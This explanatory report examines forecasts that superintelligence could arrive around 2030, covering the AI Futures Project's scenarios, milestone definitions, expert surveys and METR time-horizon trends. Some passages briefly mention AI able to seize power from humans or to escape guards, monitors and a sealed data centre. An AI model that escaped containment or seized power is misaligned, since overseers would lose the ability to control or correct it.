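# Could a mature superintelligence arrive around 2030, and what would that mean for building institutions?

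## What would a mature superintelligence be, and what does a date for it mean?

Superintelligence (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. Nobody has built it yet. In 1997, before the current AI boom, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala, *Superintelligence*, AI Alignment Forum). Some forecasters now claim that superintelligence could exist by about 2030 if nobody intervenes.

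The years 2030 and 2040 both come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy scenario published on 9 July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small US nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and Vice President JD Vance read its first scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Plan A*, the US and Chinese governments agree to hold back AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, gives 2030 as the year it would otherwise have arrived, and calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. So 2030 is the project's guess at when superintelligence arrives by default, and 2040 is a date it would like governments to bring about.

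### What happens in 2030, and what in 2040

Accounts of the scenario differ on what exactly happens in 2030. The announcement has superintelligence itself arriving that year. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers, compared the scenario with its predecessor and came to a different event: 2030 is the default year in which AI systems would fully automate AI research and development. (The same guide, in its opening summary, has superintelligence "around 2030".)

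The two readings are closer than they look, because AI systems that do AI research can build better AI systems, which do the research better still. Forecasters call the rapid, accelerating progress that might result an "intelligence explosion", and the period between automated research and superintelligence the "takeoff". Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimates the takeoff at about one year in an all-out race. Lifland counts from AI that can take over a company's coding to AI that could seize power from humans, and full automation of research falls somewhere within that year. If full automation came early in 2030, superintelligence could follow late in 2030 or in 2031, and both accounts would be roughly right. Lifland's endpoint only loosely matches superintelligence, since an AI able to seize power need not be superintelligent in every field.

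*AI 2027* had the same structure. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, summarised it in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, as an intelligence explosion that passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The year in the title was the year of the explosion. The safest reading of 2030 is therefore that AI takes over AI research that year and superintelligence follows within about a year.

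The 2030 date also reflects one person's estimate. According to Hamamoto, Thomas Larsen, who led the project, gave roughly even odds of things going that fast or faster when work on *Plan A* began. Kokotajlo expected a quicker course. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a late-July interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that his median for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. For this group, 2030 is now on the late side. Its latest update, from November 2026, unanimously gives 2027 as the likely year, provided that nobody deliberately slows things down.

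The 2040 date has a looser basis. In the scenario, governments stop raising AI capability in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and the following years go to alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what people want. In 2040 humans hand some powers of government to AIs they have come to trust, and an intelligence explosion starts soon afterwards. Alexander, who also wrote parts of *Plan A*, concedes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the explosion follows so quickly only for the sake of the story. He would give the AIs until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure of their work.

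Alexander thinks the parties to the deal should get what they want from it within a decade or two, because treaties lapse, a cheating government could make progress on hidden chips, and ordinary hardware may eventually be enough to train dangerous AI. So the 2040 date is based more on a view of how long an agreement could last than on any estimate of how long alignment takes. Kokotajlo told his interviewer he was not sure even a decade would be enough.

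The plan would also slow development. Larsen told Axios that he wanted it to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of the default of a single year. If superintelligence arrived in 2040 under *Plan A*, a government would already have had expert-level AI for five years, whereas on the default path to 2030 it might have had it for only months.

### The milestones, in order

People who argue about AI dates often have different events in mind. The milestones below run from the weakest system to the strongest.

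AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder (AC) as AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI does not have to beat every engineer at every task, because a company might employ programmers who do some things better and still keep the AI if it had to choose. With the engineers gone, an automated coder could write and maintain all the software that trains the company's next model. The coding assistants of 2026 make engineers faster, but a company that relied on them alone would soon be stuck.

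An automated coder may still be bad at deciding what to build. That takes "research taste", a sense of which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, and for now humans have more of it. The AI Futures Project uses the name Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) for a system that can take over all of AI research, including the decisions that require taste. It might be useless at anything else, but with a month and a data centre it could choose the experiments that lead to a better model, without the instructions an automated coder would need.

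The AI Futures Project defines top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as a system that matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. It could plan a cancer patient's treatment as well as the best oncologist or argue an appeal as well as the best barrister, while a Superhuman AI Researcher need not be able to do either. The group's charts also call this milestone artificial general intelligence (AGI). Other people use AGI for something weaker, AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless its author defines the term.

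Even TED-AI would be a strange thing to live with. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as like humans, but cheaper and faster, and with a population that doubles once or twice a year. Superintelligence would go beyond what any number of human experts could do. Alexander's way of drawing the line is containment. With enough care, he thinks, guards, monitors and a sealed data centre would hold AI of top human level even if it were hostile. They would not hold a superintelligence. Getting out of the best prison that human experts can design is thus one thing that a superintelligence could do and TED-AI could not. (A friendlier example is a cure that the whole of medicine would not have found in decades of trying.)

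*Superintelligent*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses a stricter definition. It requires a superintelligence to be better than all humans by a significant margin in every cognitive domain, except those like tic-tac-toe, where it must play perfectly because nobody can do better. A system that outclassed every scientist and general but was mediocre at humor would meet Bostrom's definition but not Arbital's. "Virtually every cognitive task" is closer to Bostrom's definition and more useful for a forecast, because a weakness in one field would hardly matter to the rest of the world.

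"Mature" superintelligence has no standard definition. Bostrom and Arbital both describe how able a system is, but neither grades how dependable it has become or how widely people use it. A single model in one company's data centre would pose different problems for institutions than a superintelligence that runs a good share of the world's industry. As a working definition, a mature superintelligence is past its first demonstration, reliable across the range of things it can do, able to act widely in the physical economy, and running at scale, which takes a great deal of compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems). For example, a brand-new superintelligence might design a better chip factory on its first day, while a mature one would already have built the factory and be operating it.

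Superintelligence must exist before it can mature in this sense, and the 2030 in *Plan A* is not a date for that maturity. How long maturing might take is a separate question with its own evidence.

The choice of milestone can shift a date by years even within one forecast. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?"), the Japanese trade journalist 一色 (2026) reported that the model the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 had central dates of May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Anyone who quoted "the group's date" without naming the milestone could therefore have been off by more than three years.

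A date can also refer to AI's effects rather than its abilities. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several such dates, including the time until AI changes the physical world and the time until a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. That point might come before any mature superintelligence, and perhaps before any superintelligence at all, so it could well be the real deadline for someone building an institution.

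### How to read a forecast

In forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution that spreads 100 percentage points over the possible dates, with some left over for "never". The AI Futures Project presents its forecasts as curves of this kind. Journalists and politicians then reduce the curve to one year, which discards most of the information.

That one year is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the event happens before the interval starts and a 10% chance that it happens after the interval ends or never. Here is an invented forecast for superintelligence, made at the end of 2026, with round numbers for easy arithmetic.

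| Period | Chance that it arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029–2030 | 15% | 25% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% | 50% |
| 2036–2045 | 25% | 75% |
| 2046–2060 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | |

The forecast's median is the end of 2035, and its 80% interval runs from the end of 2028 to the end of 2060. The forecaster gives a 25% chance that superintelligence exists by the end of 2030, although a newspaper would probably report the forecast as "superintelligence in 2035". The median alone doesn't determine the probability for 2030. Another forecaster could have the same median but give 2030 only 5%, by putting nearly all the probability between 2032 and 2040.

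The table's most likely years also come well before its median. The chance is highest in 2029 and 2030, at about 7.5% a year, and falls to 1% a year after 2045. AI forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape, with a long tail of later dates. One reason, according to an AI Futures Project reply to a reader, is that computing power and the research workforce are projected to grow more slowly in later years. If AI doesn't reach a milestone while growth is fast, its chance of doing so in any one later year is lower, and the remaining probability is spread over many years.

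So "a 20% chance by 2030" and "expected in 2030" are very different claims. A forecaster who gives 20% thinks it four times likelier that 2030 ends without a superintelligence than with one, and an uneventful New Year's Eve would not show that forecaster to be wrong. "Expected in 2030" usually means that the median falls there, which makes the chance about 50%. Occasionally it means that 2030 is the single likeliest year, and then the chance for that year may be below 10%. (It hardly ever means the average date. A forecast that allows for "never" has no average.)

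Larsen's 2030 was a median, or close to one. *AI 2027*, the earlier scenario, used a year that was the median only for Kokotajlo, and only when the writing started. By the time it was finished, Hamamoto notes, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. They could all put their names to a story set in 2027 without contradiction because each of them gave a date that early a serious chance.

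A real distribution shows the same features. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, who also co-wrote *Plan A*, published his probabilities for when the automated coder would arrive, as part of the AI Futures Project's update. The group's model, run with his inputs, gave 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident because a model leaves things out, so he cut them to 60% and 80%. His median therefore falls before January 2030. That still leaves a 20% chance of no automated coder by January 2035, even after eight more years of the fastest progress technically possible. The automated coder is also the lowest of the milestones, so his probability of superintelligence by each date must be lower.

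### Forecasts with a condition attached

Since August 2026, every forecast from the group has been conditional on "the fastest progress that is technically possible". The group admits that it had not been clear about this before. Its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but in practice the forecasters had given the matter little thought, and some were assuming the opposite. They now forecast what happens if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, which they consider more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown are.

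The result is a forecast of what would happen under certain conditions, not of what will happen. It accounts for physical limits. According to 一色, the December 2025 model already included power shortages, late data centres and scarce chips. The forecast leaves out laws and treaties that slow AI. It is hard to say whether it also leaves out a war over chip factories, because the only example given of an exclusion is government intervention.

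Turning the conditional forecast into an unconditional one also requires estimates of how likely the condition is and how likely the event is if the condition fails. Suppose there is a 40% chance that development continues at full speed, and that superintelligence has a 50% chance of existing by the end of 2030 if it does and a 10% chance if governments or companies slow it down. The overall chance is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, about half the conditional forecast of 50%.

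The 40% is within the authors' own range. By Hamamoto's account, five of them put the chance of a race at nearly full speed at between 25% and 50%. The 10% is invented, and the overall chance depends a good deal on it, because some slowdowns have little effect. In a variant where the leading company spends part of its lead on safety, Lifland's estimate of the takeoff's length rises only from 1 year to 1.1. If most of the realistic alternatives to a race were like that, the overall chance would stay close to 50%.

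The condition also excludes much of what institutions might do. An effective law limiting training runs, for example, would make the condition false. The conditional date therefore gives the time available if no institution, new or old, affects the pace.

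## What dates do forecasters give?

Median dates for AI of roughly human ability run from about 2027 to 2050, and one survey question produced a date in the next century. Almost none of these dates are for superintelligence. Most forecasters also don't make their dates conditional on development going as fast as is technically possible, as the AI Futures Project does, so their dates are hard to compare with the project's even where the milestones look similar.

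### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It collected the answers for the fourth in December 2024 but published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. It got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

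The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Taken together, respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. They gave the automation of every occupation a 50% chance by 2098.

Taken literally, the two answers don't fit together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could take over every occupation too, and the second date should come soon after the first. The 2023 round had the same problem, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The survey's authors can't fully explain the gap, though they think that the different definitions and questions account for part of it. (Perhaps "every task" makes people think of test questions, and "every occupation"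 makes them think of midwives and judges.)

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, researchers asked to give a probability for a fixed year made very different forecasts from those asked to give a year for a fixed probability.

Another group of forecasters showed an even larger effect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record at predicting world events. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave "transformative AI", a loose term for AI that changes civilisation, a 3.75% chance by 2070, and the experts gave it 16%. But the forecasters had also estimated some of the inputs to a model of AI arrival dates by the research group Epoch AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that, with those estimates, the model's output was 53% for the superforecasters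 and 65% for the experts. The forecasters may have distrusted the model. Even so, a forecast that changes from 4% to 53% depending on how it is derived isn't a very firm belief.

The median date from a single survey round deserves little trust. The change in that date from one round to the next is more informative, because it compares answers about the same milestone.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

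FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, with superforecasters and members of the public alongside. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running it must cost no more than five times what the human labour would. (A footnote to the same post has a harder version, AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

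Panelists first estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it did, and the medians were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen before the end of 2039 and a 75% chance that it would happen before the end of 2065.

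The experts' 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, and they give a 20% chance that it won't. Including that possibility, they give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts their even-odds date in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying medians over many people. Their chance of AGI by 2030 must be well under 20%. The question also counts AGI as having arrived only once a majority of the panel agrees that it has, which could be a while after the fact.

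The panel's average hides a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, the experts estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous hard problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of them gave a probability of at least 81% and another quarter at most 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. Still, nearly all the panel's forecasts implied much slower progress than AI company leaders were warning of.

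Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a small poll that asked about superintelligence by name. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026. The results are shares of this small group, not probabilities that AGI or superintelligence will arrive by a given date. Cybernews set a relatively low bar for AGI, defining it as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. While 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25.

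### Individuals, prediction sites and company leaders

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their personal median forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project reported that they made these changes mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and roughly mid-2033 for Lifland.

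A reader asked whether Kokotajlo's date implied even odds that, by July 2029, an AI could design and program a robot that wins a university robotics competition, if the physical assembly went perfectly. The AI Futures Project said yes.

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the dates slightly earlier again but did not settle on a single year. A commenter on the post put Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI less than two and a half years away, which means early 2029 at the latest. Lifland commented that the lasting gap between his dates and Kokotajlo's was "somewhat concerning". The project had published no newer timelines update by early October 2026.

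Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, prefers to avoid single dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, with about a one in five chance that such AI arrives within five years. He also reports that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median is 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a human does.

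Over five years, the average forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from volunteers, fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5, according to Ord. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a combined estimate from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

Company leaders give the earliest dates. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he said a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would possibly exist by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". He is the only one of these forecasters who comes close to ruling out a date after 2030. The period he considers most likely has more than a year left.

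The table lists the forecasts in order of median. In the fourth column, "over" and "under" mark figures that follow from the forecaster's other numbers.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Median | Chance by about 2030 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January and February 2025 | Smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | "Most likely" 2026–2027 | "Almost certainly" | None stated |
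| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Over 50% | Unclear on slowdowns |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 | Over 50% | Current course continues |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | TED-AI | Early 2029 at the latest | Over 50% | Fastest technically possible progress |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | Before January 2030 | 60% by January 2030 (80% by January 2035) | Fastest technically possible progress |
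| Metaculus and Manifold, December 2025 | AGI, mixed definitions | 2030 | 50% | None stated |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | About 50% | Unclear on slowdowns |
| Patel, cited March 2026 | Learns any white-collar job like a human | 2032 | Under 50% | None stated |
| Lifland, April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2033 | Under 50% | Unclear on slowdowns |
| Ord, March 2026 | Could take over the world; doubles rate of progress | 2038 | About 20% by early 2031 | None stated |
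| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 | Under 50% | None stated |
| Erdil, cited March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Under 50% | None stated |
| FRI superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI, 90th-percentile professional | 2047 | Under 40% | AGI before 2100 (80% likely) |
| FRI experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, 90th-percentile professional | 2050 | Under 20% | AGI before 2100 (80% likely) |
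| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 | Under 50% | None stated |

### From an AGI date to a superintelligence date

None of the medians in the table is for superintelligence, so any comparison with the 2030 claim has to allow for the further progress needed to reach it. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI that is better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the median professional and the best humans. FRI's AGI only has to beat the 90th-percentile professional, so it could fall short even of TED-AI.

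People who expect an intelligence explosion think superintelligence would follow soon after the automated coder. In the AI Futures Project's model, that step takes one year with Kokotajlo's settings and 1.75 years with Lifland's estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste. Lifland was more cautious in his own December 2025 forecast, giving a 30% chance that the step takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three.

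Halstead gives the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. If it arrived that month, superintelligence would have one year to follow before the end of 2030. Lifland puts the chance of that at 30%, so the overall chance would be 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. If the coder arrived in January 2028, superintelligence would have three years, Lifland's odds would rise to 60%, and the overall chance would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. This calculation is rough because it combines two people's forecasts and ignores an automated coder that arrives during 2030. Still, it suggests that someone can think coding will probably be fully automated by 2030 and give superintelligence a chance of only about a fifth to a third by the end of that year. Kokotajlo's figure would be higher, since he expects both steps sooner.

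Adding a year or two to FRI's 2050 hardly changes it, and a panelist who doubts that AI will speed up its own development would add more. FRI's experts give a later date for an easier milestone, so they disagree with the AI Futures Project by more than the dates alone suggest. Part of the difference may come from regulation, wars and recessions, which the panelists were free to allow for, and part comes from the wait for the panel to agree. But these delays would have to be very long to explain the gap between 2030 and 2050.

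The AI Impacts milestone is harder to convert into a date for superintelligence because "every task" includes physical ones, so it requires robots that can fit a kitchen more cheaply than a human fitter. A superintelligence in a data centre could exist years before that. For a mature superintelligence, which can act widely in the physical economy, 2042 may be the more relevant AI Impacts date, though the respondents were not thinking of anything far beyond human ability.

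### How the dates moved

AI researchers' date for every task has moved earlier in each AI Impacts survey, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024. Over those eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The largest jump came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an older survey in which the median date for even odds of high-level machine intelligence was around 2040 to 2050, about where FRI's experts are now. That survey used a different sample and wording, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to hesitate before extrapolating a straight line from the AI Impacts dates.

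FRI's panel has changed its forecasts too. Panelists rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of the participants who answered both times stayed within one point of their first forecast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their forecasts both earlier and later, and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the full record. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and around 2050 in early 2020. By the end of 2020 he gave even odds that the "point of no return" would come by 2030, and by the end of 2022 his AGI median was 2027. It stayed there for two years, then moved to 2028 in early 2025 and to December 2030 by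 January 2026. The two updates of 2026 brought it back to early 2029 or sooner.

Lifland's record starts later. He went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in 2022, after badly underestimating AI's progress on two benchmarks, and to 2031 by April 2025. Corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down then took him to 2033 in July 2025, and early results from the group's next model took him to 2035 that November. (For one of his earlier moves, from 2038 to 2035, he no longer remembers the reason, but thinks it was partly "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines".)

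Several newspapers treated the shift to later dates in late 2025 as an admission that the 2027 forecast had failed. They compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median or with a model run on Lifland's settings, so they were comparing different statistics and sometimes different people's forecasts. Kokotajlo's own median had moved later by about two and a half years. Ord notes that since 2023 Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later overall while Erdil's has moved earlier, so the two ends of the debate are now somewhat closer.

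### How earlier forecasts fared

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, because it either hasn't arrived or, as some people think, has arrived only once. Forecasters can be judged only on smaller predictions, and on those the broad panels have mostly expected slower progress than occurred. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

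The current panel had a similar experience within weeks. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a skilled human. FRI's experts predicted that this length, at an 80% success rate, would rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that scored 3 hours and 6 minutes, so nearly all the growth that the experts expected in eight months had already happened.

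Specialists can also underestimate how fast AI will improve. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits the writer's own January 2026 forecast of how long the software tasks AI can complete would be by the end of the year. By early March, she wrote, her figure already looked clearly too low.

The AI Futures Project has erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than has occurred. In August 2026 it compared events with its *AI 2027* scenario and concluded that the world was moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the predicted pace. It estimated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%. The scenario's qualitative predictions were less accurate. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and prioritized acquiring chips for them, and that the leading US company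 would be secure against major criminal hacker groups. Neither has happened, as far as the AI Futures Project can tell.

The authors graded their own scenario, and some of the grading involved judgement. Their worst numerical miss was public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They suspected the survey was a poor measure, because AI seemed far more prominent to them than a year earlier. A commenter replied that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, and the authors accepted that readers should trust the survey over their impressions. The dispute matters little for dates, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. A result of 70 to 90% is still good for a detailed scenario that many readers took for science fiction. However, it covers less than a year and a half, and the scenario's boldest claims, about what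 happens after AI takes over AI research, haven't been tested yet.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Around 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted it for the late 2020s. Their prediction seemed eccentric for two decades but is now close to the middle of the shorter forecasts.

The panels' record of underestimating benchmark scores lowers confidence in their late AGI dates, but it doesn't show that those dates are too late by a similar margin or that 2030 is right. Benchmarks consist of tasks that researchers can specify and score, and AI tends to do best on those tasks. A forecaster could underestimate the scores every year and still be right that AI will take until 2050 to do the rest of professional work.

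### Who answers, and what they have to gain

Apart from FRI's superforecasters, who were chosen for their record at predicting world events, the forecasters in the table mostly work on AI or follow it closely. People who expect little from a technology seldom spend a career on it, so surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent optimists, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes. The AI Impacts sample also has a bias toward later dates, because it probably includes too few staff from the leading companies, who tend to expect AGI sooner. Those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey took its addresses. Nobody knows which bias is larger, and there could be others, since nine in ten of the invited researchers didn't reply.

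Selection is probably strongest among people who work on AI risk, since someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away has little reason to join a group that prepares for it. In 2021 Lifland discounted the views of people in AI safety for this reason. His later remark about the company he kept suggests that he had stopped doing so. It also means that the medians of people who talk every week shouldn't count as independent evidence.

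Company leaders have money at stake. When Amodei gave his 2026–2027 date, he wrote that such AI would take "tens of billions of dollars (at least)", and investors are more likely to provide that for a product two years away than for one twenty years away. Company staff may know things before outsiders do, but their lead seems to be short. Anthropic began using its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and released it on 7 April, so insiders were six weeks ahead, which can't account for a disagreement of two decades.

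Commercial interest doesn't explain all the early dates. Kokotajlo's median was already 2029 before he joined OpenAI, and it stayed at 2027 for months after he left in 2024 and became a critic of the industry. The AI Futures Project gives a little weight to company researchers who expect automated AI research soon. It reasons that if nobody inside the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some insiders' belief in that date must count slightly in its favour.

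## Why do some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research before 2030?

Forecasters who expect AI to automate AI research before 2030 mostly extrapolate from trends. AI has improved on several measures at a steady or rising rate for years. They estimate what level AI must reach on one of these measures before it could do all of a company's coding, and then its research, and they extend the trend to find when it will reach that level. They also assume that the main inputs to this progress, which are computing power, money and skilled staff, will keep growing until then. Even if the trend continues, the predicted date may be too early if the measure misses much of what research involves, or if AI needs to reach a far higher level than the forecasters think.

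### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times their successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times. Its 50% time horizon is how long professionals take to do tasks that the agent is expected to complete half the time.

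Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the fitted curve as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is then 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent with this horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

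METR found in a 2025 paper that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth seems to have sped up. Poleg, whose site charts METR's results file, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. In January 2026, METR published a figure of 89 days for the period since 2024. The choice of period matters a great deal to a forecaster, because a seven-month doubling multiplies the horizon by a little over 3 in a year, while an 89-day doubling multiplies it by about 17.

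Changes to the method have mattered less. For the January figures, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the results fell within the earlier margins of error. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a month of progress if horizons double every 89 days.

A bigger problem is that METR is running out of hard tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes in spring 2025. A year later, METR reported a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and Mythos Preview fails too few. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days on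 each one. In his July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said he thought horizons were starting to grow faster than exponentially, as he had predicted, but he accepted that the benchmark could no longer show whether he was right.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that a company depends on. At 80%, Mythos Preview's horizon was only 3 hours and 6 minutes. If its 50% horizon was 16 hours, β is about 0.85, and the same curve gives a 99% horizon of roughly four minutes. (METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.)

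METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If so, requiring a higher success rate delays the date at which the horizon reaches any given length by a fixed amount. With a doubling every four months, the 80% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by nine or ten months, and the 99% horizon would trail it by more than two and a half years. An automated coder might not need a 99% success rate, though, since it can test its own programs and try again when they fail.

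AI seems to manage much longer tasks when it can check its work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources than on METR's tasks. The writer had expected them to be about 4 times longer. METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because each one comes with full instructions and a computer can score the result. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours, without an experienced colleague's knowledge of the project. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

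### Scores across many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, so it remains useful after models master one of them. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the current rate at 15 points a year.

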